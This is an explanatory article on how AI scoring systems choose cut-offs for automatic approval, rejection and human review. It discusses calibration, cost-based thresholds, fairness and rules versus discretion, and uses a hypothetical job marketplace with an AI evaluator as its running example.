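# Fixed or adjustable cut-offs for AI approval, rejection and human review

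## How a score becomes an approval, a rejection or a human review

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort large numbers of cases, such as payments that may be fraudulent, medical scans, social network posts and pieces of finished work. Many of these systems give each case a score, then approve cases with high scores, reject those with low scores and send those in between to a person. A cut-off, which many engineers call a threshold, is the score at which the system's action changes. Somebody has to decide where to set each cut-off, whether to use the same one for every kind of work, and who may change it later. A cut-off that nobody can change is easy to audit but may suit some kinds of case badly. Letting anybody change it may solve that problem, but it also allows someone to move it for a bad reason.

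### The three-way rule

The idea of a machine that declines to decide is old: *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such systems, traces it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set out the version with two cut-offs. The system first gives the case a confidence score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate that the case deserves approval. It then compares *p* with an approval cut-off *a* and a lower rejection cut-off *r*:

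- if *p* ≥ *a*, the system approves the case automatically;
- if *p* < *r*, it rejects the case automatically;
- if *r* ≤ *p* < *a*, the case falls in the review band and a person decides.

Here are invented counts for 1,000 cases, with the approval cut-off at 0.90 and the rejection cut-off at 0.20.

| What the system did | Cases | Deserved approval | Deserved rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 600 | 576 | 24 |
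| Sent to a person | 250 | 140 | 110 |
| Rejected automatically | 150 | 9 | 141 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 725 | 275 |

The 24 cases in the top row that deserved rejection are false approvals, and the 9 in the third row that deserved approval are false rejections. The escalation rate, the share of all cases that go to a person, is 25%. The same 24 false approvals are 4% of the automatic approvals, 2.4% of all cases and 8.7% of the cases that deserved rejection, so a policy that caps false approvals at 4% is unclear unless it states the denominator.

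Raising the approval cut-off prevents some false approvals and lowering the rejection cut-off prevents some false rejections, but either change sends more cases to human review. Muric and Minton show that if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the value of reviewing a case is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the chance that the automatic decision would have been wrong. This value is highest at 0.5, so when reviewers' time is fixed, the best review band is centred there. The band in the table is shifted upwards, which suits an operator more worried about false approvals than false rejections, and a simple formula based on the harm of each error gives the size of the shift. Their calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, although in practice they do.

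Some systems output a verdict and their confidence in it instead of an approval score. For a yes-or-no decision, a rejection with confidence 0.95 is equivalent to an approval score of 0.05. Accepting every verdict with confidence of at least 0.9 is then the same as setting an approval cut-off of 0.9 and a rejection cut-off of about 0.1.

### What a score of 0.9 means

All of this is simple if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes. For example, about 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 should deserve approval. The operator can then predict the number of false approvals, without checking any cases, by adding up 1 − *p* for every case the system approved. If the 600 approved cases in the table had an average score of 0.96, the prediction would be 600 × 0.04 = 24 false approvals.

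Now suppose that scores in that group run nine points too high, so that only 87% of the approved cases should have been approved. The operator still sees 600 approvals and 250 escalations, but 78 of the approvals are wrong. Muric and Minton faced a similar problem when they applied their method to a working system that matches duplicate records. They estimated a near-perfect result (above 0.985 on F1, a measure that runs to 1 and penalises both false and missed matches) with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. They had no correct answers to compare with, so the estimate assumes that the scores are calibrated, and they advise anyone setting cut-offs to test calibration first.

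The usual test sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

If the three rows of the table serve as bins, and only the top one is off by nine percentage points, the average calibration error is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. That looks small for a fault that more than tripled the false approvals. Someone who sets cut-offs needs good calibration among the cases that the system decides alone, and an average over all scores can look good even when calibration among those cases is poor.

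Calibration is not enough on its own either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, a system that assigns its overall success rate to every case. That system would score all 1,000 cases in the table at 0.725. Its calibration error would be zero, but every case would go to a person because the scores would no longer separate good cases from bad. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, so evaluators often report it alongside calibration error.

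Different kinds of systems produce scores, and those scores are miscalibrated in different ways. Face recognition software produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are after processing. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against reading this score as a probability or a "percentage match". Each developer uses its own scale, some running from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or 0 to 19,000, and a low score may mean that the images show different people or that one photograph is bad. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some police systems use a cut-off of 0.6. Of the 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police had from live face recognition at that setting in 2024–25, 2,067 (99.5%) were correct, a rate nobody could have worked out from the cut-off alone.

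Even within one product, the same similarity score can mean different odds of a true match. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested a standard correction that uses a single curve to convert similarity scores into probabilities. On one benchmark, it overestimated the chance of a true match for pairs of Asian faces and underestimated it for pairs of white faces. They point out that a single rising curve cannot fix this because it leaves the scores in the same order. The correction has to use something about the case besides its score.

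A classifier, which is trained to sort inputs into classes, outputs scores that add up to 1 like probabilities, but these scores may not match how often it is right. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that accurate neural networks were systematically overconfident, though *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes later evidence that vision transformers, a newer family of image models, are better calibrated. The brain-scan classifiers in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were instead slightly underconfident, with calibration errors of about 0.07. An operator who assumed they were overconfident and raised the approval cut-off to compensate would have sent people extra cases to review unnecessarily.

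An operator can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The error depended on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave 34.2%, compared with 9.6% from actuarial tables; for twenty years, they gave 80.5%, compared with 92.0% from the tables. On this test, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models, and 61.1% of those from models that reason at length before answering, were multiples of 5%. When scores cluster like this, moving a cut-off from 0.90 to 0.91 may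 affect a great many cases, while moving it from 0.91 to 0.94 may affect hardly any.

Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges, models that grade the output of other models, and focused on JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities. In the paper's design, an uncertain verdict goes to a stronger AI judge instead of a person, but the cut-off works the same way. Among verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV was wrong in 1.8% of ordinary comparisons between two answers and in 5.7% on a harder benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, though the second figure comes from only 7 errors. When the task was to spot false claims in free prose with no reference text to check against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the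 time, about the same as random guessing. Stronger models did little better on that prose. On the two comparison benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 41% and 25% of its errors, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have let those errors through.

A fitted correction often improves calibration a good deal. Temperature scaling, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains, divides a model's outputs by one number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards the middle and one below 1 pushes them towards the extremes, without changing the model's preferred answer. This reduced the brain-scan classifiers' calibration errors to 0.020 or less. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a rising step-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*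 (2026), it cut the calibration error of language models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032.

But the correction is specific to the cases used to fit it. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three workloads and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. For a yes-or-no verdict, those temperatures turn a raw score of 0.90 into about 0.97, 0.74 and 0.62. On new cases, only the temperature of 4.45 improved the probabilities. The other two made them worse, probably because they were fitted on small samples.

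An operator can also choose the cut-off directly from labelled outcomes, without treating the score as a probability. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for an AI judge that passes doubtful cases to people. It looks for a cut-off that keeps the error rate among the cases the AI decides below a chosen limit, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. The score then only needs to rank cases reasonably well. Setting the cut-off at 0.95 to get 95% accuracy, by contrast, assumes that the score is perfectly calibrated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that this assumption did not hold when it tested that approach with GPT-4 as the judge.

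### Four kinds of cut-off

A fixed cut-off is written into the system's code, applies to every category of task, and changes only when somebody rebuilds the system. A configurable cut-off is a setting that an operator can change. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes one in a test of police face-search software, where the user can set the number of candidates to return and the minimum similarity. A governed cut-off is also a setting, but only a named body may change it, by a stated procedure and within stated limits. With a self-adjusting cut-off, an algorithm changes the value in response to observed errors, for instance raising it after a run of false approvals.

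Whether a cut-off stays fixed over time and whether it is the same for every category are separate choices. A firm could set 0.95 for one category and 0.80 for another and never change either, or it could use one number for every category and change it every week. The fixed cut-off is the same for every category and never changes, so it is easy to mistake an objection to one of these choices for an objection to both.

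If engineers recalibrate the scores but leave the cut-off at 0.90, different cases pass even though the cut-off looks unchanged. Under the temperature of 2.15 above, for example, a case would need a raw score of about 0.99 to reach a corrected 0.90. A rule that fixes the cut-off but not the correction therefore still allows changes in which cases pass.

### A marketplace with two kinds of job

In a hypothetical online marketplace, customers post small jobs, and workers, some of them people and some AI agents, complete them. An AI evaluator checks each finished job against the customer's instructions and gives it a confidence score. Approval releases the worker's payment, rejection sends the job back unpaid, and jobs with scores in the review band go to the marketplace's staff.

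The jobs fall into two categories. In image tagging, workers label photographs, for example by marking which ones show a bicycle. There are many of these jobs, it is usually obvious at a glance whether a tag is right, and a wrong tag does little damage. In payment-software checks, workers test whether a change to a shop's checkout code still charges customers the correct amount. There are far fewer of these jobs, the evaluator has to work through the code to judge them, and a missed fault may be discovered only weeks later, after the shop has overcharged thousands of people. In both categories, a false rejection harms the worker, who has done the job but isn't paid for it.

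One position is that the marketplace should build a single pair of cut-offs into the evaluator, use it for both tagging and payment checks, and leave it unchanged. Another is that each category should have its own pair, because the consequences of errors differ so much. A third is that the marketplace may change its cut-offs, but only through a named body that follows a stated procedure and keeps within stated limits.

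The positions differ on five points. The first is drift, or how far a score keeps its meaning when the model, the equipment or the incoming work changes. The second is data, since a small category such as payment checks may never yield enough verified outcomes to support its own cut-off. The third is gaming, because workers who learn where a cut-off lies may shape their submissions to clear it without doing the job properly. The fourth is human review, specifically how many cases the staff can handle and how much their judgement adds to the evaluator's. The fifth is institutional pressure, because the people who can move a cut-off may also pay for the reviewers.

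## The case for one fixed cut-off

Suppose the marketplace builds an approval cut-off of 0.98 into its evaluator, uses it for both image tags and payment checks, and lets no one change it. It can defend this choice on several grounds. Jobs with the same score get the same decision. There is only one cut-off for engineers to test and auditors to check. Workers know the cut-off in advance and can object if the marketplace departs from it. Managers can't lower it when the review queue gets long.

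### Treating equal scores equally

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend a single cut-off for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or detain a defendant before trial. They want the decision maker to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and use it to judge everyone "according to the same standard".

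The argument rests on costs and benefits. Detention does more good the more likely a defendant is to commit a violent crime if released, so above a certain level of risk it becomes the better choice. If preventing a crime is worth twice the harm of detaining somebody, that level is 50%. If the harms and benefits are the same for everybody, so is the level. A different cut-off for one group would then mean detaining some people who should go free, or freeing some who should be detained. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, calls this "single-threshold fairness". It explains that the single cut-off is then the best one within each group as well as overall, provided that the score is close to the true probability.

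The law is another reason to use one cut-off in some fields. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, allow only one because, on their reading of US law, employers may not set different cut-off scores by race or sex, and lenders face similar restrictions. These bans concern groups of people, so they would not stop the marketplace from using 0.98 for payment checks and 0.90 for tags. They also allow a cut-off to change over time. The system that Singh and colleagues propose gives people who score above the cut-off some scarce help, such as an intensive-care bed, and raises the cut-off whenever demand would exceed supply. Capacity determined the final cut-off in over 80% of the configurations they tested.

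Applying the same cut-off to everyone does not produce equal error rates, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an evaluator gives only two scores, 0.99 and 0.60, and 0.60 falls in the review band. Established workers and new workers each submit 1,000 jobs, of which 900 and 500 respectively score 0.99. About 6% of the established workers' good jobs wait for human review, compared with 38% of the new workers' good jobs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that some imbalance of this kind is unavoidable. Calibrated scores cannot have the same average for good cases in both groups, and the same average for bad cases, unless the groups have equal shares of good cases or the predictions are perfect.

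Corbett-Davies and Goel expect accurate scores to produce such gaps when groups differ in risk, but they warn that calibrated scores can still be unfair. A bank that scored loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes, could refuse creditworthy people from minority groups even though its scores matched the average default rates. The marketplace should therefore check whether new workers score lower because their work is worse or because the evaluator has less information about them.

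### Knowing the rule in advance

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs of the two. Lawmakers bear the expense of working out a rule's content in advance, whereas a standard leaves that work to the people who must follow it and the courts that apply it. If people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to act on it than on a standard that a court will fill in later.

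An approval cut-off of 0.98 is a rule, unlike "We pay for good work", which is a standard. Working out a rule once makes most sense where the same question comes up thousands of times, as in image tagging. Decisions in the review band are closer to applying a standard, since a person judges each job after the worker has finished.

A cut-off is less useful to a worker than a speed limit is to a driver. A driver can look at the speedometer, but a worker usually cannot see the evaluator's score before submitting a job, so knowing the cut-off does little to help the worker predict whether the job will pass. The cut-off is more useful in an appeal. If a job scored 0.984 and did not get automatic approval, the worker can prove that the marketplace broke its own rule without arguing about the quality of the job. A worker whose job scored 0.974 still has to dispute the score.

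Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers decide its content, a point he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A table of fifty cut-offs, one for each of fifty categories, is as much a rule as a single number if it is published before anyone submits a job. His analysis therefore gives the marketplace a good reason to announce its cut-offs in advance, but not to limit itself to one.

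### Medical devices authorised at a stated setting

American medical devices are an example of systems whose makers set the operating point before anyone uses them. In a report on new guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the trade news site Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the US market as "locked", meaning that the algorithm could not change over time. A summary of the stroke software that Viz.AI released in 2018, reprinted by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an algorithm that measures blood vessels in brain scans "against fixed thresholds".

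Locking the cut-off keeps the evidence from testing applicable to the device in use. IDx-DR, for example, screens photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for eye disease. According to the trade magazine Clinical Lab Products, the FDA evaluated data from 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, where the device correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If somebody moved the cut-off, doctors could no longer rely on either figure.

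Another device, Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma, gives an idea of how much the figures can move. It flags chest X-rays that may show a compression fracture of the spine, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Innolitics reprints its test results at two cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Fractures flagged | Scans without a fracture left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3849 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| 0.4834 | 85.3% | 90.9% |

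The higher cut-off misses 40 more of every 1,000 patients with a fracture and raises 19 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 patients without one. A hospital that chose 0.60 would need a new test to measure its own rates of missed fractures and false alarms.

But the need for evidence rules out only untested cut-offs. It allows more than one, and the manufacturer tested two settings. The marketplace could justify separate cut-offs for tags and payment checks by testing both, although a small category may have too few verified outcomes for a reliable estimate. Device makers can also change their products later through a new submission, and they can get some changes authorised in advance, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

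### The commitment argument

The best-known argument for binding a decision maker to a rule comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker with discretion can do worse than one who must follow a rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts the earlier view that discretion was at least as good as any rule, because a central bank with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy.

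One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays. If the government could commit to never building the dams, rational people would not live on the plain. Without that commitment, it makes the best choice at each stage and still ends up with a worse result than it would have had with one.

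The mathematics takes two periods. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what people do in each period, *π*₂ the government's policy in the second, and *S* the benefit to society. A government with discretion chooses *π*₂ once *x*₁ is in the past, so it treats *x*₁ as given. A government that can commit itself beforehand also counts the effect of its promise on *x*₁:

(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

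The part before the brackets is how much people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect. The part inside is how much that behaviour matters to society, directly and through what people do later. If either part is zero, discretion does as well as commitment. The problem arises because people have already acted on their expectations by the time the government chooses. Kydland and Prescott stress that it is "not due to myopia", since the government considers the whole future correctly.

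Something similar could happen in the marketplace if a manager lowers the approval cut-off whenever more than 5,000 jobs are waiting for review. Once the queue exists, this may be sensible, because thousands of workers are waiting for their pay. But workers who expect it have a reason to submit careless jobs in bulk, since a long queue makes those jobs more likely to be approved. The executive who sets the review budget has a reason to hire too few reviewers, since a lower cut-off will make up for the shortage. The second effect is more plausible because it requires only one executive who knows the manager's habits, whereas the first requires many workers who can tell how long the queue is.

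The argument does not apply where nobody reacts to the cut-off. A blood vessel in a brain scan looks the same whatever cut-off the hospital uses, so the first part of the expression is zero for patients. The argument applies to a medical device only when there are people who can anticipate a change in the cut-off, such as the managers who decide how many radiologists to employ.

Kydland and Prescott also allowed for rules to change. They preferred simple rules, so that everyone would notice a departure, and suggested making them slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. A marketplace that had to give long notice of any change would get much of the same benefit, even with a different cut-off for each category.

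### Ten small reductions

A cut-off can also drift when nobody is anticipating anything. Suppose the marketplace's approval cut-off is adjustable and starts at 0.98, and the manager lowers it by 0.005 in each of ten backlogs. It ends at 0.93. If the scores are calibrated, a job that only just passes now has a 7% chance of error, up from 2%.

To see why each reduction looks reasonable, suppose that 1,000 jobs a week score 0.98 or more, with an average of 0.99, and that each interval of 0.005 below 0.98 contains another 100, spread evenly.

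| Reductions so far | Cut-off | Chance of error at the cut-off | Automatic approvals | Expected false approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.975 | 2.5% | 1,100 | 12 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.955 | 4.5% | 1,500 | 26 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.930 | 7.0% | 2,000 | 55 | 2.8% |

The first reduction spares the reviewers 100 jobs a week, of which only two or three are bad. They would have to check about 44 of those jobs to catch one error, so the manager's decision to let them through is reasonable. In the last 100 jobs released, about one in 15 is bad. Reviewers would catch about three times as many errors there for the same effort, but the manager is now comparing 0.930 with 0.935, not with 0.980. No single reduction raises the share of wrong approvals by more than about 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss on a weekly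 report. When a backlog clears, there is also no queue of people pressing for the cut-off to be raised again.

Unlike the government on the flood plain, this manager is being short-sighted, and could see the problem by adding up the effects of the ten decisions. A fixed cut-off prevents the first reduction, while a minimum of 0.95 would stop further reductions after the sixth and leave the manager some room in a real emergency. Whether the marketplace needs a fixed cut-off depends on who enforces the minimum, which offers little protection if the same manager can change it.

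### When the same score means different things

The main objection to a fixed cut-off is that applying the same number to everyone does not guarantee consistent treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A court that detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore detain women with a seven and release men with a six, who were more likely to reoffend.

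The court could fix this with separate cut-offs, such as seven for women and five for men. It could also estimate risk separately for each sex and apply one cut-off to the corrected scores, which can lead to exactly the same detentions. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to correct the scores. Wisconsin uses risk tools designed separately for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted them in a 2016 sentencing case. A system can therefore apply one cut-off to everyone's corrected scores and be fairer because it treats two people with the same raw score differently.

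The meaning of a score can also change over time. Suppose an update to the marketplace's evaluator raises every job that used to score 0.96 to 0.98, which is enough to pass. If the old scores were calibrated, the chance of error at the cut-off has doubled from 2% to 4%, even though nobody decided to relax the standard. Four of the manager's reductions would have had the same effect.

This refutes the equal-treatment argument for a fixed number. Fairness requires accurate scores, and one cut-off is fair only if a given score means the same thing, and errors are equally serious, in each category and each year. The argument from testing and auditing partly holds. An auditor can still confirm that nobody changed the 0.98 cut-off, but the error rates from the original test apply only while the jobs and the evaluator stay much the same. The argument from predictability also partly holds, because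 workers can still hold the marketplace to its published number, but they cannot assume that work that passed last year would pass today.

The strongest argument for a fixed cut-off is that managers cannot relax it under pressure. It is the strongest because it concerns what managers are able to do and what other people expect them to do. But the evaluator has to be fixed too, or a manager could clear the queue by switching to a version that gives higher scores.

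## The case for separate cut-offs for each task category

An error in a payment check can cost the marketplace far more than an error in an image tag. Supporters of separate cut-offs conclude that approving a payment check should require higher confidence, even if the evaluator's scores are equally accurate for both kinds of job. The marketplace can calculate how much higher from rough estimates of the costs.

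### From costs to cut-offs

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to decide, assuming all errors are equally bad. "Reject" in the title means declining to decide, not turning a job down. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the version in which one of the two kinds of error is worse than the other.

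The idea is to take whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Let *K* be the cost of a false approval, *L* the cost of a false rejection and *v* the cost of a review. For a job with probability *p* of deserving approval:

- approving it costs (1 − *p*) × *K* on average;
- rejecting it costs *p* × *L* on average;
- reviewing it costs *v*, again assuming that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

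Approval is no dearer than review when (1 − *p*) × *K* ≤ *v*, and rejection is cheaper than review when *p* × *L* < *v*. Rearranging these gives the approval cut-off *a* and the rejection cut-off *r*:

*a* = 1 − *v*/*K*

*r* = *v*/*L*

A review band exists only if *r* is below *a*, which requires *v* to be less than *KL*/(*K* + *L*). Otherwise, review is never worthwhile, and the system should approve every job with *p* of at least *K*/(*K* + *L*) and reject the rest. Elkan (2001) derives this cut-off for a choice between two actions from the same principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

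Here are the results for the marketplace, with invented costs.

| | Image tagging | Payment-software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false approval | 10 | 200 |
| Cost of a false rejection | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of a review | 2 | 4 |
| Approval cut-off | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Rejection cut-off | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Review cost at which the band disappears | 5 | 18.2 |
| Single cut-off if there is no review | 0.50 | 0.91 |

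Image tagging fits Chow's case, in which both kinds of error cost the same and the band of scores sent to human review is centred on 0.5. A payment check costs twice as much as an image tag to review and twice as much to reject wrongly, so the two categories happen to have the same rejection cut-off and need different cut-offs only for approval.

The marketplace doesn't have to express these costs in money. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decisions unchanged, so only the ratios matter. A manager just has to judge that missing a payment fault is about 50 times as bad as spending time on a review, and that a wrong tag is about five times as bad as a review.

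### What sharing a cut-off costs

Suppose a payment check and a tagging job both score 0.90. Approving the payment check costs 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average, while reviewing it costs 4. Approving the tagging job costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, while reviewing it costs 2. Any shared approval cut-off will therefore produce the wrong decision for one of them.

To see how much this adds up to, suppose that 1,800 tagging jobs and 180 payment checks a week have calibrated scores between 0.80 and 0.98, spread evenly. With separate cut-offs, the evaluator approves all these tagging jobs and staff review all these payment checks, at a total cost of 2,700. A shared approval cut-off adds the following:

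| Shared approval cut-off | Extra cost, tagging | Extra cost, payment checks | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 3,240 | 3,240 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 640 | 1,140 |
| 0.92 | 720 | 360 | 1,080 |
| 0.98 | 1,620 | 0 | 1,620 |

The best single cut-off, 0.92, still costs 40% more than separate cut-offs. If a marketplace uses 0.98 for every category to be safe, its staff check 1,800 tagging jobs to find 198 bad ones. Those reviews cost 3,600 but prevent harm worth only 1,980.

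One objection is that the costs are guesses. Hu calls the need to specify them a source of subjectivity, and notes that people may know the costs of errors from the application but generally don't know the costs of declining to decide. That is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 0.98 as a scientific result. But a shared cut-off involves a guess about costs too. By using 0.98 for tagging, the marketplace assumes, knowingly or not, that a wrong tag does 100 units of harm, ten times the figure in the table.

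Rough guesses are enough to get much of the benefit. If the manager put the harm of a missed payment fault at 100 when it was really 200, the payment cut-off would be 0.96. On the same assumptions, that error would cost 40 a week, compared with 1,080 for the best shared cut-off.

### How finely to divide the work

The logic doesn't stop at categories. Elkan illustrates this with a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys a customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. For a payment of *x* dollars, the bank should approve if the probability that it is legitimate is at least

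(*x* + 20) / (1.02*x* + 40)

This comes to 0.60 for a $10 payment, 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment that has a 95% chance of being legitimate and accept a $10 payment that has a 65% chance. If the bank knows the amount of each payment, "card payments" is too broad a category for one cut-off.

Payment checks in the marketplace vary in the same way, since a fault in a large retailer's checkout does more damage than one in a market stall's. The marketplace could split the category by shop size, or calculate a cut-off for each job. Finer divisions fit the costs better, but they leave fewer verified outcomes in each category and give workers more chances to get a job into a lenient one. It makes sense to stop splitting a category when its jobs have similar enough costs that another split would save little. Tagging and payment checks still need separate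 cut-offs, because the cost of a false approval differs between them by a factor of 20.

### Different costs or different calibration

A second reason to use separate cut-offs is that the same score may mean different things in different categories, as a COMPAS score of seven did for women and men. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed several cut-offs tied to the classes the system chooses between. It tested this method on remote-sensing images. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type, usually rank cases correctly but tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1. He advises finding by experiment which score corresponds to the probability the operator wants, and putting the cut-off there.

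But the operator can instead correct the scores and keep one cut-off, as Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred for COMPAS. Suppose the developers trained the evaluator on jobs of which 90% were good, and its scores were accurate for that mix, but only 70% of payment checks are good. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting the scores to a new share of good cases. It assumes that only the share has changed, so that good payment checks look to the evaluator like the good jobs it was trained on, and bad ones like the bad. The formula is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that a job is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

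corrected odds = original odds × (odds for the new share ÷ odds for the old share)

A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. The share of good jobs has fallen from 90% to 70%, which lowers its odds from 9 to about 2.33. The corrected odds are therefore 49 × 2.33 ÷ 9, or about 12.7, which is a probability of 0.93. The marketplace would approve payment checks at an expected cost of about 15 when it could review them for 4.

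The marketplace could correct the scores and keep the cut-off at 0.98, or leave the scores as they are and raise the cut-off to about 0.995. The same jobs pass either way, but correcting the scores is better because it keeps a factual question separate from a value judgement. Engineers can use outcome data to check whether 98% of jobs with a score of 0.98 are good, but not to decide how bad it is to overcharge a customer. A cut-off of 0.995 mixes the two, so somebody who inherits it cannot tell whether the marketplace was being cautious about payments or making up for an evaluator that scores too high.

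Recalibration removes only the second reason for separate cut-offs. Even if a tagging job and a payment check both have a true 90% chance of being good, only the payment check needs a review.

To use one cut-off for every job, a marketplace could convert each job's score into the expected harm of approving it, divide this by the cost of a review, and approve the job if the result was 1 or less. This would approve exactly the same jobs as separate cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.98, so separate cut-offs can be a way of applying one standard consistently. Corbett-Davies and Goel defended a single cut-off on the assumption that costs and benefits were equal for everyone. Where these differ between categories, the same reasoning leads to different cut-offs.

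### When tuning gains little

Even so, separate cut-offs may not be worth the trouble. In *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026) tested cut-offs on a model that performs two tasks with each photograph from a car's dashboard camera. It picks suitable actions from a list of four, such as stopping or turning left, and the reasons for them from a list of 21, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian in the way. The model scores each action and reason and selects those above the cut-off.

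The researchers tried nine cut-offs, from 0.1 to 0.9, on about 4,500 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, an established driving dataset. They calculated each F1 score in two ways, averaging over images and averaging over the types of action or reason. These are some of the scores, out of 100.

| Cut-off | Actions, by image | Actions, by type | Reasons, by image | Reasons, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
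| 0.1 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 45.37 | 32.21 |
| 0.3 | 71.85 | 69.32 | 54.17 | 37.44 |
| 0.4 | 71.72 | 69.53 | 54.77 | 37.62 |
| 0.5 | 71.35 | 69.59 | 54.06 | 36.65 |
| 0.9 | 62.62 | 65.33 | 36.10 | 23.97 |

In their abstract, Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi conclude that fixed cut-offs are suboptimal and that this kind of analysis can significantly improve performance. The improvement seems more modest in their figures. Every measure is within one point of its peak at cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.5, as they acknowledge later in the paper, so the usual 0.5 was already close to the best. Of the nine cut-offs tested, a shared cut-off of 0.4 is the best for reasons on both measures and within 0.13 points of the best for actions, so giving each task its own cut-off would have gained almost nothing. The large losses are at extreme cut-offs such as 0.9, which lowers one of the scores for reasons by more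 than 18 points.

A broad range of cut-offs can do about equally well because, at the right cut-off, approving a job costs the same as reviewing it, so a wrong choice about a job scoring near that point costs little. If scores are evenly spread, the extra cost grows with the square of the distance from the right cut-off. For the marketplace, setting the payment cut-off at 0.97 instead of 0.98 adds 10 a week, while setting it at 0.80 adds 3,240. An operator should look first for categories whose cut-off is badly wrong, and doesn't need to fine-tune cut-offs to the second decimal place.

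The driving study is weaker evidence about the harm errors cause. It covers one model on one dataset, with no option of asking a person. F1 also gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight, although overlooking a pedestrian is much worse than braking for one who isn't there. If the researchers had weighted errors by the harm they cause, the best cut-offs for different actions and reasons might have differed widely.

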